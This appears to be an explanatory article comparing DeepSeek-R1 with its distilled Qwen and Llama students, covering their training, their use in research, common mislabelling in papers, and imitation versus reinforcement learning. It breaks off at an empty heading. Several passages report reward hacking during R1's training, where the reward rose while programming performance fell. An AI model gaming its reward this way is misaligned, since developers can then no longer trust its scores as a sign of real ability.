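# Distilled dense reasoning models as stand-ins for large mixture-of-experts reasoners

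## How DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models were made

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, with weights that anyone may download, and credited its reasoning ability mainly to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a reward scores the model's outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six far smaller models called R1-Distill. It made them by fine-tuning ordinary Qwen and Llama models, from Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 samples of text that came out of R1's training. They write in much the same style as R1, and the best of them come within ten points of it on a well-known mathematics competition.

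Many papers that draw conclusions about "reasoning models" or "DeepSeek-R1" rest on experiments with these students, which DeepSeek trained to imitate text rather than by reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four models. Three had learned their reasoning by distillation, two of them from R1, and only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had gone through reinforcement learning itself. This is clear from the paper's methods section but not from its title. Whether a finding about a student also holds for R1 depends first on what the two models share, and the record of their training shows much of this.

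### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

R1 and its students differ in architecture as well as in training. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each new token with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. One of the students started from Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model for which Qwen lists 32.5 billion parameters in 64 layers.

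A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion (about 5.5 per cent) are active for any one token. It therefore does roughly as much computation per token as the 32B student, and about half as much as the largest student, which has 70 billion parameters. However, R1 needs much more memory than either student, because any of its 671 billion parameters may be needed for the next token.

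### Reinforcement learning on the base model

R1 started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that this corpus contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3-Base had therefore seen plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning alone may not fully explain R1's reasoning.

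DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no fine-tuning beforehand, and called the result R1-Zero. It used a short template to prompt the model for a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own tags. Fixed rules computed the reward, half for accuracy (the final answer matches the reference, or the program passes its tests) and half for format (the reasoning sits inside the tags). The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage because, over a long run, a model tends to learn to exploit their flaws, which is known as reward hacking.

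The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation. For each question the current model writes a group of $G$ answers (DeepSeek used 16), and each answer $o_i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage $A_i$, which measures how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

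Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and since every reward lies 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is 0.5 too. The first and fourth answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and the second and third get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, reasoning included. (With the sample standard deviation the values would be ±0.87, with the same signs.)

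If only one of the four answers had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success on a hard question counts for more than a common one on an easy question. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the question contributes nothing to training.

The full objective, which training maximises, wraps this advantage in two restraints:

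$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $o_i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip limits how much a single answer can gain from one round of updates. The last term lightly penalises drift from a reference copy of the model ($\beta$ was 0.001). DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps. The model could therefore move a long way from V3-Base over thousands of steps.

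R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on but spiked after step 8,000. No fine-tuning examples had demonstrated these habits. They spread because answers containing them tended to score better, or at least because they appeared alongside whatever raised the score.

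### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one passage of reasoning, and it was poor at writing and at general questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek built R1 in four further steps, which reused only text that R1-Zero had written, not its weights.

That text became the "cold-start" examples. The team collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero answer each several times, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, tidied the language. Human annotators rewrote reasoning traces in a more conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues describe the motive as product-driven, because users like first-person reasoning that sounds like a person thinking. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or to avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes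 "I". Guo and colleagues also warn that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". This matters when reading R1's traces as evidence of how a machine thinks, because DeepSeek chose some of their style.

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the cold-start examples to produce a checkpoint called Dev1, then ran the first reinforcement-learning stage on it. The settings were close to those for R1-Zero, with an added reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. To find out how this reward affects performance, the team ran a trial on the 7B student as a stand-in for R1, and found mathematics about level and coding slightly worse. They cite the result when they discuss R1's own training.

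DeepSeek then used Dev2, the checkpoint from the end of this stage, to generate most of a new, much larger training set by rejection sampling. Dev2 answered each prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. Material from DeepSeek-V3's own training data brought the set to about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base again and fine-tuned it on this set for two to three epochs (passes through the data), which produced Dev3.

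The last step was a second reinforcement-learning stage of 1,700 steps. Reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards. For everything else, DeepSeek trained two reward models, which are networks that score a response. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses and scores only the final summary that the user sees. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scores the entire response, so the safety training acted on the reasoning trace as well as the answer. The reinforcement-learning data itself contained 12,000 questions on harmlessness. DeepSeek used both reward models only in the final 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

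Guo and colleagues tested the model at each point:

| Checkpoint | Latest training step | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning of V3-Base on cold-start examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement-learning stage | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning of V3-Base on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
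| R1 | Second reinforcement-learning stage | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

Codeforces is a site for competitive programming, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers the answers to general instructions.

DeepSeek twice returned to V3-Base and carried over the gains of reinforcement learning only as training text. R1-Zero took about 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that the project spent on training and data, but it influenced R1 only through the examples it generated. R1 is V3-Base fine-tuned on 800,000 samples and then trained with 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Dev3, the checkpoint before those steps, is itself a distilled model, like the six students but with a very large base. R1 therefore differs from its students in its base model and the final 1,700 steps, a narrower difference than the usual, correct contrast between a parent trained by reinforcement learning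 and students trained by imitation suggests.

### What the students imitate

The students received the fine-tuning and nothing after it. Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt $x$ and a finished text $y$ of $T$ tokens, and minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the sample. The position adds about 0.11 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training raises all these probabilities.

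Reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek used it on reasoning problems, reinforces any of the model's answers that score above their group, whatever method produced them. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the student to reproduce the exact wording of text it didn't write. A student that would have solved the problem differently incurs loss at every token where its method diverges from the sample. DeepSeek discarded failed answers before training the students, so fine-tuning didn't train them against those failures. The student also predicts each token from the sample's preceding text, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes during training.

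Halfway through one of the mathematics samples that Guo and colleagues print, the trace reads "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". Fine-tuning on this sample makes a student more likely to write those words, whether or not the check caught anything. In R1-Zero, by contrast, checks of this kind became common under a reward for correct answers. A student's checks may well work too, but its training objective did not select for that, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a given "wait" has any effect.

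The term "distillation" applies somewhat loosely here. Raschka (2025) explains in *Understanding Reasoning LLMs* that a student in classical distillation also trains on the teacher's logits, the scores the teacher gives to every possible next token. DeepSeek's students trained only on finished text and received none of R1's weights or internal activity. On the day of release, Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, called the new models a family "derived from that base", but this is wrong about the lineage of the six distilled models, whose weights descend from Qwen and Llama.

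In the model card published with the weights, DeepSeek describes the students' training data as "samples generated by DeepSeek-R1", and most people who use the students repeat that. The appendices of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper are more exact. According to appendix B.4.3, the students were trained on the data set described in appendix B.3.3, which was also used to produce Dev3. The reasoning samples in that set came from "the checkpoint of the first-stage RL training", which is Dev2. Raschka reads the record the same way, and says the data came from an intermediate checkpoint of R1 and from DeepSeek-V3.

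Dev2 comes before the second reinforcement-learning stage, and so before the safety reward model had any effect. The students' reasoning samples therefore came from a model that had not yet gone through R1's safety training. The finished R1, which people usually mean by "the teacher", wrote none of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that there is no documented safety-specific training for the students either.

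Part of the data set is not reasoning data. DeepSeek took much of this part from the fine-tuning set of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with its own post-training, so it may contain refusals of harmful requests. The paper lists writing, factual questions, "self-cognition", translation and some software engineering, but no safety category. The distilled models therefore probably saw few refusals, though this is a guess.

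The share of non-reasoning data depends on whether it is measured in samples or tokens. The text of the paper gives about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, which would make the share a quarter. The detailed count has 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science, 10,395 in logic and 177,812 (22 per cent) under "general". (The gap between 177,812 and 200,000 probably consists of software-engineering samples that DeepSeek counted under code.) General samples average only 1,420 tokens, against 6,094 for mathematics and 7,436 for code, so they make up only about 6 per cent of the tokens. Since the loss adds up over tokens, this smaller figure is likely the better guide to how much the general data shaped the students. DeepSeek-V3 wrote some of the reasoning traces in the general data. For certain tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write out its thinking before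 the answer, with instructions on tone and paragraph length, and had annotators check the result.

Outsiders cannot easily examine the training data or the teacher model. In the paper, DeepSeek promises to release the data but gives a placeholder instead of an address. OpenThoughts, which made an open attempt at the same thing with fewer samples, labels DeepSeek's 800,000 samples "closed" in the model card for its *OpenThinker-32B*. DeepSeek does not list Dev2 among the models whose weights it has released. Researchers who want to compare a student with its teacher therefore have to use the finished R1, a later model than the one the student copied.

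### The six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned each student for two to three epochs and left reinforcement learning "to the broader research community", although it expected this to raise scores substantially. The starting checkpoints below come from the *DeepSeek-R1* paper and match the six in DeepSeek's model card. All scores are DeepSeek's own.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
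|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
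| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1 Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

The two smallest students come from Qwen2.5-Math, a line that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The 8B, 14B and 32B students come from general base models. Qwen lists the training stage of the 32B base model as pretraining only and advises against using such a model for conversation. Only the 70B student comes from a model already tuned to follow instructions, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and that tuning included training on human preferences. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to any of the students, but the 70B model may have had some from Meta.

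These differences matter when someone compares a student with "the original model" to see what distillation changed. NVIDIA, which hosts the 8B student, lists its base as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper lists Llama-3.1-8B, and the licence note on DeepSeek's card specifies "Llama3.1-8B-Base". DeepSeek did the training, so its account should take precedence. A researcher who followed NVIDIA's card would compare the student with a chat model that declines many harmful requests, and might conclude that distillation had removed refusals that the real base model never had. DeepSeek also mentions slight changes to the students' configurations and tokenizers (the components that cut text into tokens), so a student differs from even the right base in more than its weights.

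On AIME 2024, R1 scores 79.8 per cent, the 32B student 72.6 and the 1.5B student 28.9, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. The competition has thirty problems, so on average the 32B student solves about two fewer than R1, and the 1.5B student about fifteen fewer. When the most common answer among the 64 attempts is scored instead, R1 and the 70B student both reach 86.7 per cent. "The distilled models" is evidently too broad a label for any claim about closeness to R1. The 1.5B model is tempting because it is cheap to run, but it scores far below R1 even in mathematics, the subject its base model specialised in.

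Other testers get different numbers. OpenThoughts measured the 32B student at 76.7 per cent on AIME 2024, higher than DeepSeek did, but at 57.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where DeepSeek reports 62.1. Epoch AI's page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* lists 56 per cent for the 70B student on GPQA Diamond, against DeepSeek's 65.2. Prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules can all shift a result by several points, and a seven-point gap between parent and student is not much larger than that.

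Dev3 trained on the same samples as the students, with the same kind of loss, so its lead over them comes mostly from its larger base model. On AIME, the 32B student trails Dev3 by 5.5 points and R1 by 7.2, so only 1.7 points separate Dev3 from R1. The pattern is similar on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a test of contest programming. On Codeforces, however, the second reinforcement-learning stage, which turned Dev3 into R1, accounts for 283 of the 338 rating points between R1 and the 32B student. Ratings from ten contests are noisy, and the split is approximate on every test because batch sizes and learning rates differed, but on most of these tests the larger base model contributed more than the final reinforcement learning.

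That final stage had its largest effect on general instruction-following, which AlpacaEval and ArenaHard both test with a model as judge. Between Dev3 and R1, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and the ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek reported results for the six distilled models in mathematics, science and programming, but not on either of these tests. Its safety evaluation covers R1 and DeepSeek-V3 but none of the distilled models.

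## Why researchers use the distilled models, and how papers describe them

Researchers outside DeepSeek have used the six students to study refusals, faithfulness and internal features, mainly because almost any laboratory can run them.

### What it takes to run each model

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights mostly as one-byte (8-bit) numbers, so its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB. (Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists 685 billion parameters for the files, or about 685 GB.) The 8B student's weights are two-byte (16-bit) numbers, so they take up 16 GB.

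Many university groups use large data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory. R1 needs at least nine of these for its weights alone. The 8B student fits on one and leaves 64 GB free. The 32B student's weights take 65 GB, which leaves little room on a single card. DeepSeek's instructions, as reprinted by the hosting company Novita AI, start that model on two. The 70B student needs 140 GB, so it requires at least two cards.

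Compression reduces all these figures. MLX Community's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-8bit* stores the 8B student in two files of 5.36 and 3.17 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. LM Studio's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* lists a minimum of 5 GB of system memory, which an ordinary laptop has. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, offers a compressed version of *DeepSeek-R1* itself, with many of its weights cut to 1.58 bits. The model would take about 133 GB if every weight were cut that far, so the real files must be larger. This version can run on a few GPUs. However, rounding the weights this coarsely changes the activations, so a researcher who studies the compressed copy is also studying a stand-in for R1.

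Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often starts by storing activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The 8B student has 32 layers, and each passes on 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 0.26 MB per token, or 1.6 GB for a trace of 6,000 tokens, roughly the average length of the mathematics samples in DeepSeek's training set. R1 has 61 layers, each passing on 7,168 numbers per token, so the same trace takes 5.2 GB. R1's activations therefore take up about three times as much space as the student's, while its weights take up 42 times as much. For most groups, the main obstacle to studying R1 is running the model, much more than storing its activations.

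Computing gradients widens the memory gap further. A gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and training needs one for every parameter it adjusts. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser's records. The 8B student therefore needs 128 GB, while R1 needs 10.7 TB, which would fill more than 130 of the 80 GB cards. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of this memory requirement by freezing the original weights and training small matrices alongside them, but the frozen weights still have to fit in memory.

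The number of runs is another reason to use distilled models. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 1,946 prompts, generated five reasoning traces for each and sampled five answers from each trace, for up to 48,650 answers per model. In a second experiment they cut traces into sentences and generated ten new completions from each cut. A trace of 50 sentences takes about 500 completions, most of which include much more reasoning.

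Training experiments also require many runs. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied what a small model's weights retain when its teacher gradually stops reasoning at length. They made the teachers by averaging the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model in six proportions. They did this for three pairs of models, two of which used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the reasoning model. Each of the 18 resulting teachers solved 4,000 mathematics problems. They then trained three small models on each teacher's solutions, using three random seeds, which produced 162 sets of LoRA matrices before any control runs. With R1 as the reasoning model, even making the teachers would have meant averaging two models of 671 billion parameters.

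Memory is a weaker reason to choose a student when an experiment only needs the model's text, because companies such as Novita AI run the full R1 on their own hardware and rent out access. Hosted models usually return only text, so they do not help researchers who need activations or gradients, and tens of thousands of long answers still cost money. But a group that needs a few thousand answers can usually get them from R1 itself, and if it tests only a student, it does so for convenience.

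### Tools that already work

The students have the same architecture as ordinary Qwen and Llama models, so software written for those families runs them with little or no change. DeepSeek says so in its instructions, and also warns that Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, did not yet support R1 directly. A researcher in early 2025 could therefore load a student with code from an earlier Llama project, but needed separate software for the parent. Fine-tuning is similarly easy. Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B* page has code for loading the student into the company's training software.

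In February 2025, the month after DeepSeek released the students, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University published a set of sparse autoencoders for R1-Distill-Llama-8B under the name Llama Scope R1. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break a model's activations into separate, more readable features. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page includes an autoencoder with about 32,000 features for layer 15. Anyone can browse the features there, so a graduate student can start studying the model without training anything.

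Few groups could do the same for a model of R1's size. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) give training sparse autoencoders as an example of a technique that becomes computationally prohibitive at this scale. The company Goodfire has nevertheless trained some on the full R1. Hu and colleagues also complain that many findings hold only for the model studied. Ready-made tools probably make this worse, because they lead many researchers to study the same 8B model.

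The distilled models are also convenient because each has a published base model, and Alibaba or Meta has tuned most of those bases into chat models too. Kim and colleagues relied on this when they averaged the weights of two models, which only makes sense if both were trained from the same base.

### How widely researchers use them

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers study each model. Hu and colleagues organize their survey by research question and don't tally the models. Download counts are the closest available measure, but they are a poor one.

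On Hugging Face, the *DeepSeek-R1* collection page shows these counts, without stating the period they cover:

| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.47 million |
| R1 | 1.21 million |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 345,000 |
| R1-Zero | 5,030 |

The 32B student has about twice as many downloads as its parent, while the 70B student has fewer than a third as many. R1-Zero has about one download for every 490 of the 32B student's. It would be the natural choice for studying the effects of reinforcement learning by itself, but it is as large as R1.

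Several things can distort such counts. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, relies mainly on Hugging Face counts of downloads and of new models fine-tuned from each release. Interconnects, a newsletter that explains the report's methods, warns that totals depend heavily on how analysts clean the data. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has isolated spikes of more than ten million downloads. Some users also download the same model repeatedly. According to the website AI World, large models such as DeepSeek-R1 look much more popular when each user is counted only once, so the 32B student's lead over R1 could shrink or disappear in a count of users. Downloads also combine research with commercial and private use, and a laboratory may download a model once and write five papers about it. The counts show that the students are popular, but they don't measure what share of research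 depends on them.

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show that the practice has lasted. In March 2025, two months after the release, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six students in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the 7B and 8B students later that year. In January 2026, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatAD*, included the 7B and 8B students among the models they compared with a chatbot for spotting anomalies in time series. Kim and colleagues, also in 2026, used the 1.5B and 8B students, although DeepSeek had released V3.1 and V3.2 by then and the same experiment included a newer Qwen3 reasoning model. These four papers were chosen because they use the students, so they can't show how many others do.

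### How papers describe them

Yamaguchi and colleagues give the correct base models for both of their distilled models and state that neither was trained with reinforcement learning. Other descriptions contain mistakes that can change what a result appears to mean.

Sun and colleagues describe the 7B student in an appendix as "enhanced by DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and reasoning optimization techniques". Taken literally, this is wrong, though it could refer to the teacher, whose text the student was trained to copy. They also credit the student with Qwen's strong multilingual and instruction-following abilities in the appendix, and list it in their tables as "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B", which omits "Math" from the base model's name.

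The tables also include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's general chat model. In finding anomalies over several turns of conversation, the chat model reached 69.4 per cent accuracy and the student 51.0. The student never had reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the chat model. The 18-point gap is therefore not evidence that such training lowered accuracy, though a reader who trusted the appendix might conclude that it did. Sun and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and their own chatbot's results do not depend on it.

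Zhang and colleagues made a mistake that affects their main comparison. To measure how distillation changes a model's safety, they compared each of six students with what they took to be its base. In every case they named an "Instruct" model, one already tuned for chat. According to DeepSeek's paper, this is correct only for the 70B student, so the other five comparisons are between a student and a chat model made from the same base. The hosting service OpenRouter and NVIDIA make the same mistake about the 8B student.

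On multiple-choice questions about risky content in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 91.6 per cent and the 14B student 81.9. Zhang and colleagues read the gap of almost ten points as a decline caused by distillation. It may equally reflect a gain from Alibaba's chat tuning, which the student never had. Telling these apart would require testing the base Qwen2.5-14B model. In the 70B pair, which does support a before-and-after comparison, the score fell by about five points, from 87.4 to 82.6.

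The error matters more in another part of their test, which counted how often the models refused risky questions. Four students refused less often than the chat models they were compared with, the 1.5B student refused equally often, and the 70B student refused more often (55.1 per cent against 52.5). The 70B pair is the only one with the right base model, and its refusals went up slightly after distillation.

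Hu and colleagues' survey cites this study and one other for the claim that distilled reasoning models refuse harmful requests less often than their base models. The claim appears in a chapter on failures that begins "RL [reinforcement learning] enhances reasoning capabilities but also induces unintended effects" and includes lack of safety among those effects. A reader would reasonably conclude that reinforcement learning makes models refuse less. That may be true, but showing it requires evidence from models that went through reinforcement learning, which a study of distilled models can't provide.

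The same survey concludes its section on internal mechanisms by saying that "RL-trained models" learn when to use abilities that base models already have. At least two of the studies cited in that section have "distilled" in their titles. If distilled models also learn this, then a model can learn it without itself being trained with reinforcement learning.

A smaller naming problem is that Neuronpedia's feature panel labels the 8B student "DEEPSEEK-R1-LLAMA-8B", without indicating that it is distilled. If someone copied a chart from there into a talk, the audience could easily mistake it for a finding about R1.

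A loose label is sometimes harmless. Kim and colleagues call their students "large reasoning models", the same term that Hu and colleagues use for models like R1. But Kim and colleagues study what a small model learns from long written solutions, so it hardly matters how the teacher learned to write them. They also correctly describe each chat model as another model fine-tuned from the same base as the student. The label becomes a problem when a paper draws conclusions about reinforcement learning or about what distillation removed, because those conclusions depend on training details that the label leaves out.

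### Other small reasoning models

A researcher who cannot run R1 has alternatives to the distilled models, and each is closer to R1 in some respects. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that two open reasoning models can differ in several ways at once, including their type of supervision and style of reasoning. It therefore helps to set out how each alternative differs from R1.

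Qwen3-8B is a distilled model too. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that it skipped the reinforcement-learning stages that its teacher, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through. It is therefore no more useful than an R1-Distill model for studying what reinforcement learning does. It first trained on text from the teacher (off-policy distillation), as DeepSeek's students did. It then wrote the text itself and trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token (on-policy distillation). This second stage gave it some practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which DeepSeek's students lacked.

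Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, the same order used for R1. It is a dense model about the same size as the 32B student, so it runs on the same hardware. Open-Reasoner-Zero is an open project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. It has no safety stage and no fine-tuning on polished examples, so it is a small counterpart of R1-Zero rather than of R1.

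Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning comes in two versions. According to Hariri and colleagues, Microsoft trained the first on selected reasoning traces, then added reinforcement learning with rewards for correct outcomes to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Researchers can compare the two to see what the reinforcement learning changed. They can't do this with R1, because DeepSeek has not released Dev3, the checkpoint from just before R1's final reinforcement learning.

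OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of these that is a mixture-of-experts model like R1. Besides reinforcement learning, it had explicit safety training by a method called deliberative alignment. In this method, the model first learns from examples to recall written safety policies and reason about them in its trace. A second model then rewards it for safe behaviour. R1's safety training also used a reward model but, as far as DeepSeek's paper shows, did not teach R1 to recall written policies.

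| Model | Type | Training for reasoning | Shared with R1 but not with the students | Still different from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | Distillation, partly on its own outputs | Practice on its own outputs | No reinforcement learning; architecture, base model, size |
| QwQ-32B | Dense | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Architecture, base model, size |
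| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Dense | Reinforcement learning on a base model | Reinforcement learning | No fine-tuning or safety stage; architecture, base model, size |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Dense | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Architecture, base model, size |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mixture-of-experts | Reinforcement learning, with safety policies | Architecture, reinforcement learning, safety training | Base model, size, method of safety training |

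Of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-20B has the most in common with R1 on paper, but that makes it hard to compare with the other three, which are distilled. When it behaves differently from them, the cause could be its architecture, its reinforcement learning, its safety training or OpenAI's data, and four models are too few to separate these.

The 32B models offer a cleaner comparison for studying what reinforcement learning adds. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, QwQ-32B and the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model all start from Qwen2.5-32B, so they have the same size and architecture. Their training data still differ, and Alibaba has published little about QwQ's. A group with the hardware to run R1-Distill-Qwen-32B can also run the other two.

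## Training experiments that compare imitation with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared the two training methods on one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions, with no fine-tuning beforehand, and called the result Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. The other copy became the 32B student. The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* also include QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model:

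| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled student scores 25.6 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Zero on AIME 2024, a gap of nearly eight of the thirty problems. DeepSeek concludes that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

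This comparison shows which recipe makes the better 32B model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Qwen2.5-32B-Zero had to find correct solutions by itself, while the student received about 800,000 finished samples, most of them from Dev2, a model with twenty times as many parameters that had already been through reinforcement learning. Some of the 25.6 points may come from knowledge already in DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the long R1-Zero run, or from the way DeepSeek selected the samples. A cleaner test would distil Qwen2.5-32B-Zero back into Qwen2.5-32B, and that student would be unlikely to score much above 47.

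The table is relevant to choosing a stand-in because R1 scores 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, which puts the student much closer to R1 in ability than a model of the same size trained with R1-Zero's method.

### The same comparison with a weaker teacher

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to separating the effect of the training method from that of the teacher. They trained copies of each base model on the same questions, some by reinforcement learning and others by fine-tuning on solutions from a Qwen2.5-14B model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The 0.5B model had a 1.5B teacher instead. They averaged accuracy over three mathematics tests, all easier than AIME.

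Reinforcement learning beat distillation in every case except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of DeepSeek's 7B student. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone, but the team had the resources to test this only on models of up to 3B parameters.

The ranking is the reverse of DeepSeek's. The most obvious difference is that the teacher had 14 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, which suggests that much of the R1-Distill models' lead comes from having R1 as their teacher. The easier tests may also explain part of the reversal. The amount of data probably matters less, since *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation on a small number of examples can beat reinforcement learning from the same base model. The paper attributes this to the distilled model having learned to try several approaches and keep track of its own progress.

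### Reinforcement learning on small models

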